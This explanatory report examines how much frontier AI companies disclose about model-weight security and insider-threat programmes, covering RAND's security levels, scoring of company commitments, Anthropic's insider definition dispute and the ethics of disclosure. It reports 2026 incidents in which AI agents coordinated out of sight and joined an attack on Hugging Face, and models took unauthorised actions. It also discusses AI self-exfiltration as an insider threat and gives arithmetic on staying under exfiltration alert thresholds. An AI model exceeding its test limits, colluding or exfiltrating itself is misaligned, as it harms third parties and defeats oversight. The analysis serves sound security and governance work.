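# What AI companies can and cannot disclose about model-weight security and insider-threat programmes

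## What are model-weight security and insider-threat programmes, and who needs to know about them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's consent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, therefore need two related kinds of protection. Model-weight security consists of technical and physical measures that stop people copying the files. An insider-threat programme consists of the rules, staff and monitoring an organisation uses to deter, detect and handle theft or sabotage by people with authorised access.

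AI companies say they secure their model weights and run insider-threat programmes, but they publish little that would let anyone check. Whether they are right to withhold information depends on what it is, who would read it and their reason for withholding it.

### What a thief would get

The usual reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the US research organisation RAND (2024) based on published literature and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. Its case for protecting weights in particular is largely economic. Training a model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power, and the weights are the result of all that spending. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand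 tokens (about 750 words), and a thief would pay only this running cost. The thief would also need the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), but RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights and thinks an attacker might work it out from them.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft at once, and the thief can make more copies. The developer can watch for abuse, block requests and suspend accounts only while the model runs on its own servers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, added that the new holder can also remove the developer's safety training. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a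 Mistral model in early 2024.

The concern does not apply to models whose developers release the weights on purpose. RAND notes that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public.

Research ideas and a model's capabilities can also be stolen without copying its weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend, since the files of a frontier model run to terabytes and most uses of the model do not require anyone to read them in full. Research ideas are harder to defend. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that these ideas sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. An outsider can also imitate a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a method known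 as distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A company could therefore truthfully report that nobody has copied its weights, even if it has lost much of what made them valuable.

### Attackers and security levels

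RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways someone could reach the weights or get closer to them, and sorted them into nine categories. Many are familiar from any office network, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and a forgotten second copy on a badly protected server. Others have little to do with software. For example, attackers might bribe or blackmail an employee, get their own candidate hired, tamper with equipment before delivery or break in with weapons.

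To judge which of these vectors matter, RAND divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Experts then scored how likely a single operation by each class would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. By their scores, eight vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for one or both of the strongest. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about states. They also agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The scores for the strongest attackers may well be too low, since several national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

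The five security levels follow from the five classes. Each level describes a system that can probably hold off the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making a moderate effort |
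| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Major criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority |

SL2 is mostly ordinary good security practice applied everywhere. The company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, encrypts them, logs every sensitive interaction, requires hardware security keys and hires an outside firm to test its defences. The whole relevant development team may still have access, and researchers may have made untracked copies inside the internal network. SL2 does not try to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

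At SL3 the company has to assume that the attacker is an employee or is using an employee's account. It keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff work with them only through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. A server limited to releasing 400 kilobytes an hour could release about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. RAND advises a wide margin because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief. If the useful part of that model came to only 100 gigabytes, a year's output would equal 3.5 per cent of it. SL3 also calls for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

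At SL5, weights that are not in production use sit on a network with no outside connection. Under one of RAND's two storage options, no more than 50 gigabytes of data of any kind may leave that network in a month. Everyone who enters is supervised. Eight independent layers of security protect the weights, and the protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified material. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

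In May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first version of a standard for the top level. In August, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the middle level into 262 specific controls. RAND's researchers think a company could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months.

An outsider cannot tell from any of this which level a given company has reached. RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims "SL3" based on them is reporting its own interpretation. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Her estimate is now well over a year old, and she said at the time that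 nobody states the answer publicly.

### What an insider-threat programme contains

Insider-threat programmes are much older than AI companies, and RAND took most of its recommendations from US government guides. The main parts of such a programme are vetting, access limits, monitoring, investigation, response and oversight.

Vetting starts before someone is hired and continues afterwards. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. Limits on access include the caps described above and a rule that at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so that nobody can weaken the controls alone. Monitoring combines automatic alerts for signs such as a sudden jump in outgoing data with human review of samples of activity. RAND wants staff to know about the monitoring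 because knowing about it acts as a deterrent. Colleagues are also part of the monitoring. In a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended in a conviction for taking data.

Investigation needs a channel for reports and someone obliged to follow them up. Response can range from cutting off an account to calling the police. Oversight means checking the programme itself, including the people who run it. RAND's benchmarks approach oversight mostly through testing, such as giving an outside team real employee credentials and seeing how far it gets. At SL4, they add instructions for reporting a suspected senior official to someone outside the company, such as the FBI. This raises a difficulty, because tools used to detect theft can also identify whistleblowers.

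A recent case shows several of these parts at work. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on or about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that it had been installed about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded an engineer near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors later alleged that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's family, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported. These are allegations, and his lawyer, quoted in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*,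 called them out of character and stressed that he is charged with unlawful recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

The alleged target was conversation, and nothing in the charge concerns weights. This is the kind of leak that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have in mind, and a limit on server output would not catch it. The criminal complaint also made public a notable amount of detail about cameras, dates and room access.

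Thiergart argued that companies should treat their own AI models as a new kind of insider, because a model that works inside the data centre with some autonomy might try to copy itself out or take control of resources. Background checks are no use against that threat, so companies have to rely more on containment and monitoring.

### Who wants the information, and what for

Different readers would put the information to quite different uses, and most of them do not need the same detail.

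Members of the public bear part of the risk if a company loses control of a dangerous model, but they have no contract that entitles them to ask questions. To decide whether to trust a company and whether to support tighter rules, they need to know roughly which attackers it is prepared for and whether it has had serious breaches, but not details such as where its cameras are.

Most customers choosing a supplier want assurance that the service will not be compromised, but a customer that runs the model on its own premises may hold a copy of the weights and need practical instructions for protecting it. Investors want to know whether theft could wipe out much of the value they are paying for. They are an awkward audience, though, because at SL4 RAND wants companies to vet investors in case one uses its influence to undermine security.

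A regulator would check whether a company does what the law or the company's own commitments require, and act if it falls short. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, RAND lists four elements that an enforcement regime needs: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification of compliance and means of enforcement. Auditors do the verifying, so they need the most detail of anyone. The outside testers in RAND's SL3 benchmark see the system's design and code and can ask for anything else they need to test other parts of it.

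Rival developers could learn from one another's defences and avoid repeating mistakes, but they could also copy expensive work or learn whom to recruit. Employees need to know what the company monitors, what it forbids and how to raise a concern. Mint reports that OpenAI has warned staff in training sessions about strangers who strike up friendships, offer money or listen in cafés, and that Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. However, RAND recommends that most employees not know which decoy files (honeypots) the security team has planted.

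Attackers read whatever the public reads, which is why the choice of audience matters so much.

### Three different reasons for silence

Companies and their critics often confuse three claims: that a company should not disclose something because attackers would benefit, that it would rather not because it would lose money, reputation or an advantage over rivals, and that it is not allowed to because a law or contract forbids it. Even careful writing can blur them. RAND accepts that developers hold information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", a phrase that leaves open which of the three applies.

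A company might withhold the number of employees who can copy a model's full weights because a foreign intelligence service could use it to judge how many people are worth approaching. It might also withhold the number because it is embarrassingly high, or because the company gave it to a government agency under an agreement that restricts release. The public sees no number in any of these cases, but the right response differs. A security reason should be backed by evidence of what an attacker would gain from that particular detail, and if the reason is sound, publishing would be unwise even if the company were willing. A company can drop a commercial reason, such as embarrassment, at any time, and a legislature may decide that the public interest outweighs it. If the restriction is legal, the public needs to know whose permission the company needs, which text imposes the duty and how much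 it covers.

Arguments about publishing model weights also do not carry over to publishing the practices that protect them. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the model, while someone who reads that a company requires two approvals for each copy has learned something about an obstacle but still has to get past it. RAND published detailed recommendations for all five levels without giving anyone a model to run. A company can also often change a practice after revealing it, for example by altering how it reviews access requests or moving its decoys. A mistaken disclosure would be much harder to repair if it concerned something that takes years to rebuild, such as the layout of a data centre.

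## How much do AI companies disclose about these practices?

At the end of 2024, only one of 16 prominent AI companies had published evidence that it ran an insider-threat programme covering its models. Companies have written much more about safety since then, but much of it concerns protections they plan or recommend to the whole industry rather than ones they already have. Some of the most specific information came out only after security failures in the summer of 2026.

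### Scoring the White House commitments

The figure of one in 16 comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which checked whether companies had kept eight commitments to the US government. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The third commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights.

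The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each one, which made 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers each made all 480 judgements separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent). The whole team then discussed the rest until they agreed on a score.

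That level of agreement is decent but not high. Companies earned a little over half of the points, so two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

Three indicators cover weight security, and each uses the White House's own wording:

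- **Cybersecurity practices for weights:** the company stores and works with the weights "in an appropriately secure environment".
- **Insider-threat detection:** the company has a robust programme, comparable to the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets.
- **Limits on access:** only people whose jobs require it can reach the weights.

Five companies earned points with their own evidence. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one.

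The evidence was mostly brief. On cybersecurity, Anthropic listed measures such as requiring two people for sensitive actions, OpenAI described secure research environments, Microsoft described security controls specific to its models, and Amazon explained how it protects weights on its cloud service. On access, OpenAI said its internal AccessManager service controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Microsoft described identity checks and logs of access requests, and Google said it limits access to staff with a business need. Only Anthropic earned the insider point, because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. This evidence did not show how the company vets staff, what it monitors or who investigates a report.

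Some of the scores were close calls, and another pair of scorers might well have decided differently on Anthropic's or Google's point for access. Anthropic missed the point because its policy discussed tools for managing access without tying them specifically to weights. Google earned it for a general statement about business need, even though Wang and colleagues found nothing about weight security in the training of its Gemini models.

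The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference is due entirely to Palantir, a data-analysis company. Wang and colleagues list it in the text among 11 companies that scored zero, but in their detailed table they give it all three points by default because they did not consider it a frontier developer. The 16 companies' percentage scores add up to 267 without Palantir's default marks and 367 with them, which gives averages of 16.7 and 22.9 per cent. The lower figure is the better one to use here, because the score of a company with no frontier weights to guard is not evidence about disclosure. Leaving Palantir out altogether would make the average about 18 per cent.

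Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, whichever figure one uses. The next lowest, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaged 34 per cent. The average across all 30 indicators was 53 per cent.

### What a score of zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence; the company may still have had protection. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may stay silent for security reasons or because it lacks the authority to release information, but they argue that most could say more without harming themselves. They also criticise the White House for not creating a way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

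The scoring rules also made zeros more likely. Evidence had to concern the company's flagship model, so general corporate security did not count. Amazon did not get the insider-threat point because nothing it published on the subject was specific to its Nova models. IBM and Nvidia sell related security services but had not clearly disclosed using them for their own models. It would be surprising if companies of that size had no insider-threat programme.

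Meta scored zero even though it had said it intended to detect insider threats, because the researchers gave no credit for an intention without evidence that Meta had acted on it. Meta also deliberately released the weights of its Llama models, so the commitment could apply only to models that it had not yet released or did not plan to release.

A point in Wang and colleagues' scoring is only weak evidence of good security, because a company can earn it by describing a practice that doesn't work or that not everyone follows. They cite a phrase from one company's account of its progress, "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", as an example of a claim made without proof. Their scores therefore measure disclosure reasonably well but are of little use for ranking companies by security.

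### What companies have published since 2024

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks by June 2026. It links the timing to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. However, the later documents in the table show that more text does not necessarily mean more evidence on the three indicators.

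| Company | Finding by Wang and colleagues for the end of 2024 | Later public documents | RAND levels mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity practices and an insider programme; no explicit limit on access to weights | July 2026: will "maintain or improve on" existing protections; aims to search logs for "concerning behavior by insiders" | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
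| OpenAI | Cybersecurity practices and limits on access; no insider programme | 2025: sets a "High" security standard; audit findings to be "summarized publicly" | – |
| Google DeepMind | Limits on access only (scored as Google) | 2025: recommends stronger security as models become more capable | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations |
| Meta | None of the three; an intention to detect insider threats | By June 2026: a fuller safety framework | – |
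| xAI | Not scored, as it did not sign the commitments | By June 2026: a fuller safety framework | – |

Anthropic's later documents are the most detailed on these points. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections and to run ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It also wants to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

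The log-searching plan is a goal, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta no credit for a goal. If they applied the same rule to version 3.4 alone, Anthropic might lose the insider point it earned from an earlier version. Losing the point would not mean Anthropic had dropped its programme. The policy promises to maintain existing protections but doesn't list them all, so readers have to look elsewhere for the rest.

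Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the security measures in place on a given date and discuss how well they work. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic may leave sensitive material out of the public version, but since July it has had to acknowledge each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason.

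The same July revision reduced what Anthropic's own staff see. Previously, everyone with regular clearance was to receive the full report, but now at least 200 employees must receive it and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information matters to its risk assessment but is too sensitive to share across a growing company.

Anthropic also reports on its progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among its main areas of work, and *Previous goals* is an archive of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a target of January 2027 for better internal testing of its safeguards against misuse, and it recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. Outsiders can use such a record to see whether a company says it met a deadline, but they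 need other evidence to judge the quality of the work.

Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that listed its voluntary commitments alongside its actions, but noted that the page did not show whether those actions were sufficient. Anthropic still maintains a similar overview, last updated on 23 July 2026.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set out a "High" security standard built around general themes and left a "Critical" standard for later. It did not specify which attackers the High standard should stop, so it is hard to compare the standard with RAND's scale or to tell when OpenAI has met it. OpenAI's promise to summarise audit findings publicly could be more useful if the summaries cover results as well as intentions.

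Google DeepMind's 2025 framework did refer to RAND's levels. It recommended security "generally aligned with" SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL4 for others, with SL4 reserved roughly for AI that can carry out AI research with hardly any human involvement. Using these levels gives outsiders a clearer idea of which attackers the company has in mind. But Google DeepMind presented them as recommendations for the whole industry, and added that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. Recommending SL4 for a future model also doesn't imply that the company has reached SL2 today.

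Anthropic similarly distinguishes its recommendations for the industry from its own commitments. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. In the same policy, it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unconditionally on its own.

In versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* before 2026, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made some of the measures depend on what competitors do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company reasoned that if it paused alone to meet a standard, it might fall behind less careful developers, which it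 thinks would be bad for safety.

That may be a good reason for changing the commitment, but the change makes the policy less informative about security. Under the old commitment, outsiders could infer that a model in use should have the protection required for its level, provided Anthropic kept its word. They cannot infer this from a recommendation to the industry, so they now depend more on what Anthropic reports about the measures in place.

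### The dispute over insiders and ASL-3

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the clearest example of how much a few words can matter in these documents. The company has used these groups of safeguards since 2023. They look like RAND's security levels (SLs) but belong to a different scale, so a company that meets ASL-3 has not necessarily reached SL3.

The difference is largest for insiders, whom RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Anthropic intended its ASL-3 Security Standard to protect against most attempts to steal weights, including those by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and roughly ten other groups with comparable resources.

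Anthropic narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders on 14 May 2025, shortly before first applying it. According to Anthropic's list of revisions, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state was involved.

The new definition classed an insider as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access to them. Everyone else was a "basic" insider. The standard therefore still committed the company to protecting the weights from employees who could not get access to those systems, but not from employees who could.

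Anthropic defended the change by pointing to the two harms that ASL-3 was meant to prevent. The first was that many people might use an unrestricted model to help make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so they added little to the risk. The second harm involved advanced AI research, where Anthropic worried more that a model might sabotage work from inside the company than that someone might copy the model's weights.

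The argument is reasonable as far as terrorism is concerned, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about a rival company or a government getting the weights. It also leaves unclear whether the standard covers an outside attacker who takes over the account of an employee with access and so gains the same access. That could depend on whether this counts as an outside attack or an insider one.

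Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which required it to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams. He noted that Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If senior executives at one of those companies ordered such a team to take the weights, he argued, the team would have physical access to the machines and could probably succeed. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

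Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its deployments, including those in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships. He later told Habryka that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said that the scenario fell outside the policy, and doubted that executives at these companies would want to steal from a partner.

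On this reading, executives and some staff at a cloud provider counted as insiders. Habryka thought this definition was too broad, because most readers would take "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic. He had expected the excluded group to number perhaps 50 to 100 people and estimated that the broader definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to the systems that process weights, a much broader criterion than authorised access to the weights.

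Habryka's reading seems closer to what an ordinary reader would have understood, since the standard listed "internal employees" among the threats it covered and did not mention staff at cloud companies. But Karnofsky's reading has some basis. He cited a US government definition of insider threats, and a contractor with authorised access is similar to an employee in some practical ways. He also said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

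The exchange did not settle how secure the weights were. Habryka inferred from the number of data centres that Anthropic probably lacked special physical controls in all of them, but he had no direct evidence. Clinton gave an assurance that nobody outside the company could check. They debated the meaning of "insider" partly because so little had been published about the arrangements with cloud providers.

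Version 3.4 does not resolve the question. Anthropic no longer lists specific controls for future levels, having decided that this was too rigid. Its recommendations to the industry now refer to "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests that "insiders" includes more than employees, but Anthropic does not define who else counts. For highly capable models, it recommends that even a company's chief executive should not be able to bypass internal limits on use. This is much more demanding than the ASL-3 treatment of insiders, but it too is a recommendation, not a description of what Anthropic has done.

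### Why general transparency scores do not help much

Indices that compare AI companies may not show which of them discloses most about security. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave the grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

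None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about weight security or insider-threat programmes. The closest ones cover rewards for finding system vulnerabilities, internal monitoring of models, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and the assessment of how companies treat risk can include security measures. But a company could score well on most of these without revealing anything about who can copy its weights.

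The section on information sharing, where Anthropic scored a B+ and xAI a D, has ten indicators. They include whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models, reports under international commitments and engages with proposed regulation. Anthropic's higher grade is not evidence that it has told the public more than xAI about insider threats.

The grades for safety frameworks are a little more relevant, since a company would normally describe its approach to security in its framework. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The main criticisms were that frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. Those weaknesses would also make claims about weight security hard to check, but each grade covers the whole framework, not just security.

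The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method inspired Wang and colleagues, has a similarly broad purpose. It scores developers on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model's properties and how people use it. An overall transparency score from such an index cannot replace separate results on weight security, insider threats and access.

### What came out after the 2026 incidents

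Companies' disclosures became more specific in the summer of 2026, when they had to explain why their models had gained access to other organisations' computers. In these incidents, models acted outside the limits of tests; employees did not copy weights. The incidents are still relevant because the same company has to contain its models, monitor its systems and notice when something goes wrong. As Thiergart argued, a model working inside a company can also be an insider threat itself.

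OpenAI's case began with an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI said in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, that it had found on 20 July that its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) were probably responsible. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

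METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation on 26 August, so readers did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's version of events. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's own report included plans for better security around such models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

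Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, explains that the company's models reached the internet because a test environment run by an outside firm was misconfigured. Anthropic had intentionally switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The post also discusses another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which a model took unauthorised actions after the institute deliberately gave it internet access.

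The follow-up measures were more concrete than the safety policy's general promises. ITPro reported that Anthropic was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, changing how it contains and monitors models, and setting new rules for outside testers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) mentions real-time monitoring, stronger isolation of test environments and stricter controls on training. Anthropic was also planning an independent review with METR.

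The number of engineers moved to security is hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked on it before, how long the move will last and what the engineers will achieve. Faster detection of incidents would be better evidence of improvement.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that by the company's own account the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a critic's inference, but the dates do suggest that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

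In a follow-up, Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release testing had given no sign that the models could misbehave this seriously. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, but concedes that such problems remain hard to find in advance.

The policies describe which threats a company has considered and what it hopes to do about them. The incident reports give evidence of whether particular controls worked, including how long failures went unnoticed. But they cover only failures that somebody found, and in both cases the company began to work out its own part in the incident after another organisation had gone public. The reports are also about containing models. An equally frank account of a human insider who tried to copy a model's weights could be harder to publish, because it might identify the person or reveal how the company caught them.

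## Does publishing security practices help attackers?

Publishing security practices can help attackers, but how much depends on what the company publishes. A thief learns very little from reading that a company encrypts its weights, because any competent thief would expect that. But if the company publishes how much outgoing data sets off an alert, the thief may learn how to copy a model without setting it off.

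### The cases for and against secrecy

Anyone planning to steal a model's weights has to work out where they are stored, who can access them and what would raise an alarm. Published details can save some of this work and point the attacker towards the weakest spot. Reading them is also safer than questioning an employee or trying a stolen password, either of which may attract attention.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a military base, which nobody expects to reveal where its booby traps are. Peter Swire is an American law professor who worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House.

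The argument against secrecy is that it also hides weak defences from people who could fix them. For example, according to Swire, a German rule for the Enigma cipher's daily settings in the Second World War banned swapping a letter for its neighbour in the alphabet at an important stage of encryption. The Germans wanted to avoid easy guesses, but once the Allies discovered the rule, they had far fewer combinations to test. Because the rule was secret, no friendly outsider could have pointed out the mistake.

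Organisations may also hide more than they need to. Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is best for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they face no market test. Frontier developers have competitors, but customers can hardly reward the company with the best weight security if they can't tell which one it is.

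*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and security practices among the areas where outsiders know too little about AI companies. The report, which California's governor requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach in which companies publish information and outsiders have ways to check it.

Computer-security researchers have mostly sided with openness. They criticise defences that rely on attackers not knowing how they work as "security through obscurity", and some call the alternative "security by transparency". Openness still allows for delay, and people who find a flaw often give the product's maker time to prepare a fix before they announce it. Much of this approach consists of shared habits that grew out of experience, with few written rules.

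Habits of openness about security developed largely around encryption and software that attackers can obtain and study. Barry Fitzgerald, a supporter of open-source software, pointed out in a mailing-list exchange, Swire's *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), that a company's internal defences are different. Open-source advocates want people to be able to inspect the programs they receive, but Fitzgerald noted that under the usual licence, someone who changes a program and keeps it in-house doesn't have to show anyone the changes. The usual case for open code therefore doesn't show that a company should publish the layout of its own network. This distinction doesn't justify silence either, because the public bears some of the risk of a theft even though it hasn't received a copy of anything.

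### Why Kerckhoffs's principle fits encryption better than monitoring

The best-known rule against relying on obscurity is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the 19th-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Under this principle, an encryption system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

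The principle works because a key is small, easy to change and extremely hard to guess. Swire describes a toy cipher that numbers the letters in order from a chosen starting point, so A might be 1 or 25. An attacker who knows the method has only 26 starting points to try. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need roughly 10 billion billion years to try them all. Publishing the method then hardly helps the attacker, and it lets outside experts look for mistakes. If a key leaks, the owner can replace it and keep the rest of the system, although anything a thief has already copied and unlocked is lost.

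A company can name the standard method it uses to encrypt its weights without helping attackers much. But a chip normally needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the company still has to control and monitor the machines that run it.

Monitoring often depends on details that attackers don't know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert goes off when someone moves more than 300 megabytes out of a secure network in a day. An insider who knew the threshold could take 299 megabytes a day without setting off that alert. After a year, they would have about 109 gigabytes, or 11 per cent of a one-terabyte model. The security team could change the threshold after a leak, as it would change a leaked encryption key. However, it might never learn of the leak, and it has few thresholds to choose from, because a very low one would cause too many false alarms.

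Some controls on outgoing data would still work if published. In RAND's example, a server can release only 400 kilobytes an hour and blocks anything above that limit, so a thief who knows the limit still can't exceed it.

Random checks can also remain effective after a company publishes how often it makes them. The company needs to hide only which sessions it will check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers examine a random 10 per cent of sessions and recognise every theft they see. A thief who needs 20 sessions has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of going undetected, even if the thief knows the 10 per cent figure. If reviewers recognise a theft only half the time, that chance rises to 36 per cent.

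Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design a defence and doesn't require anyone to publish the design. A company can build defences that would survive exposure and still keep the details secret as an extra obstacle to attackers. But outsiders can't distinguish this company from one whose defences would fail if the details became known.

### Swire's model

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that the programmers' slogan "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" are each right in some circumstances. His model considers how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases.

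| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that both sides already know | Open source: the code of a widely used program, which many experts can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a hidden trap | Information sharing: a warning about a new flaw, which defenders need but attackers could use |

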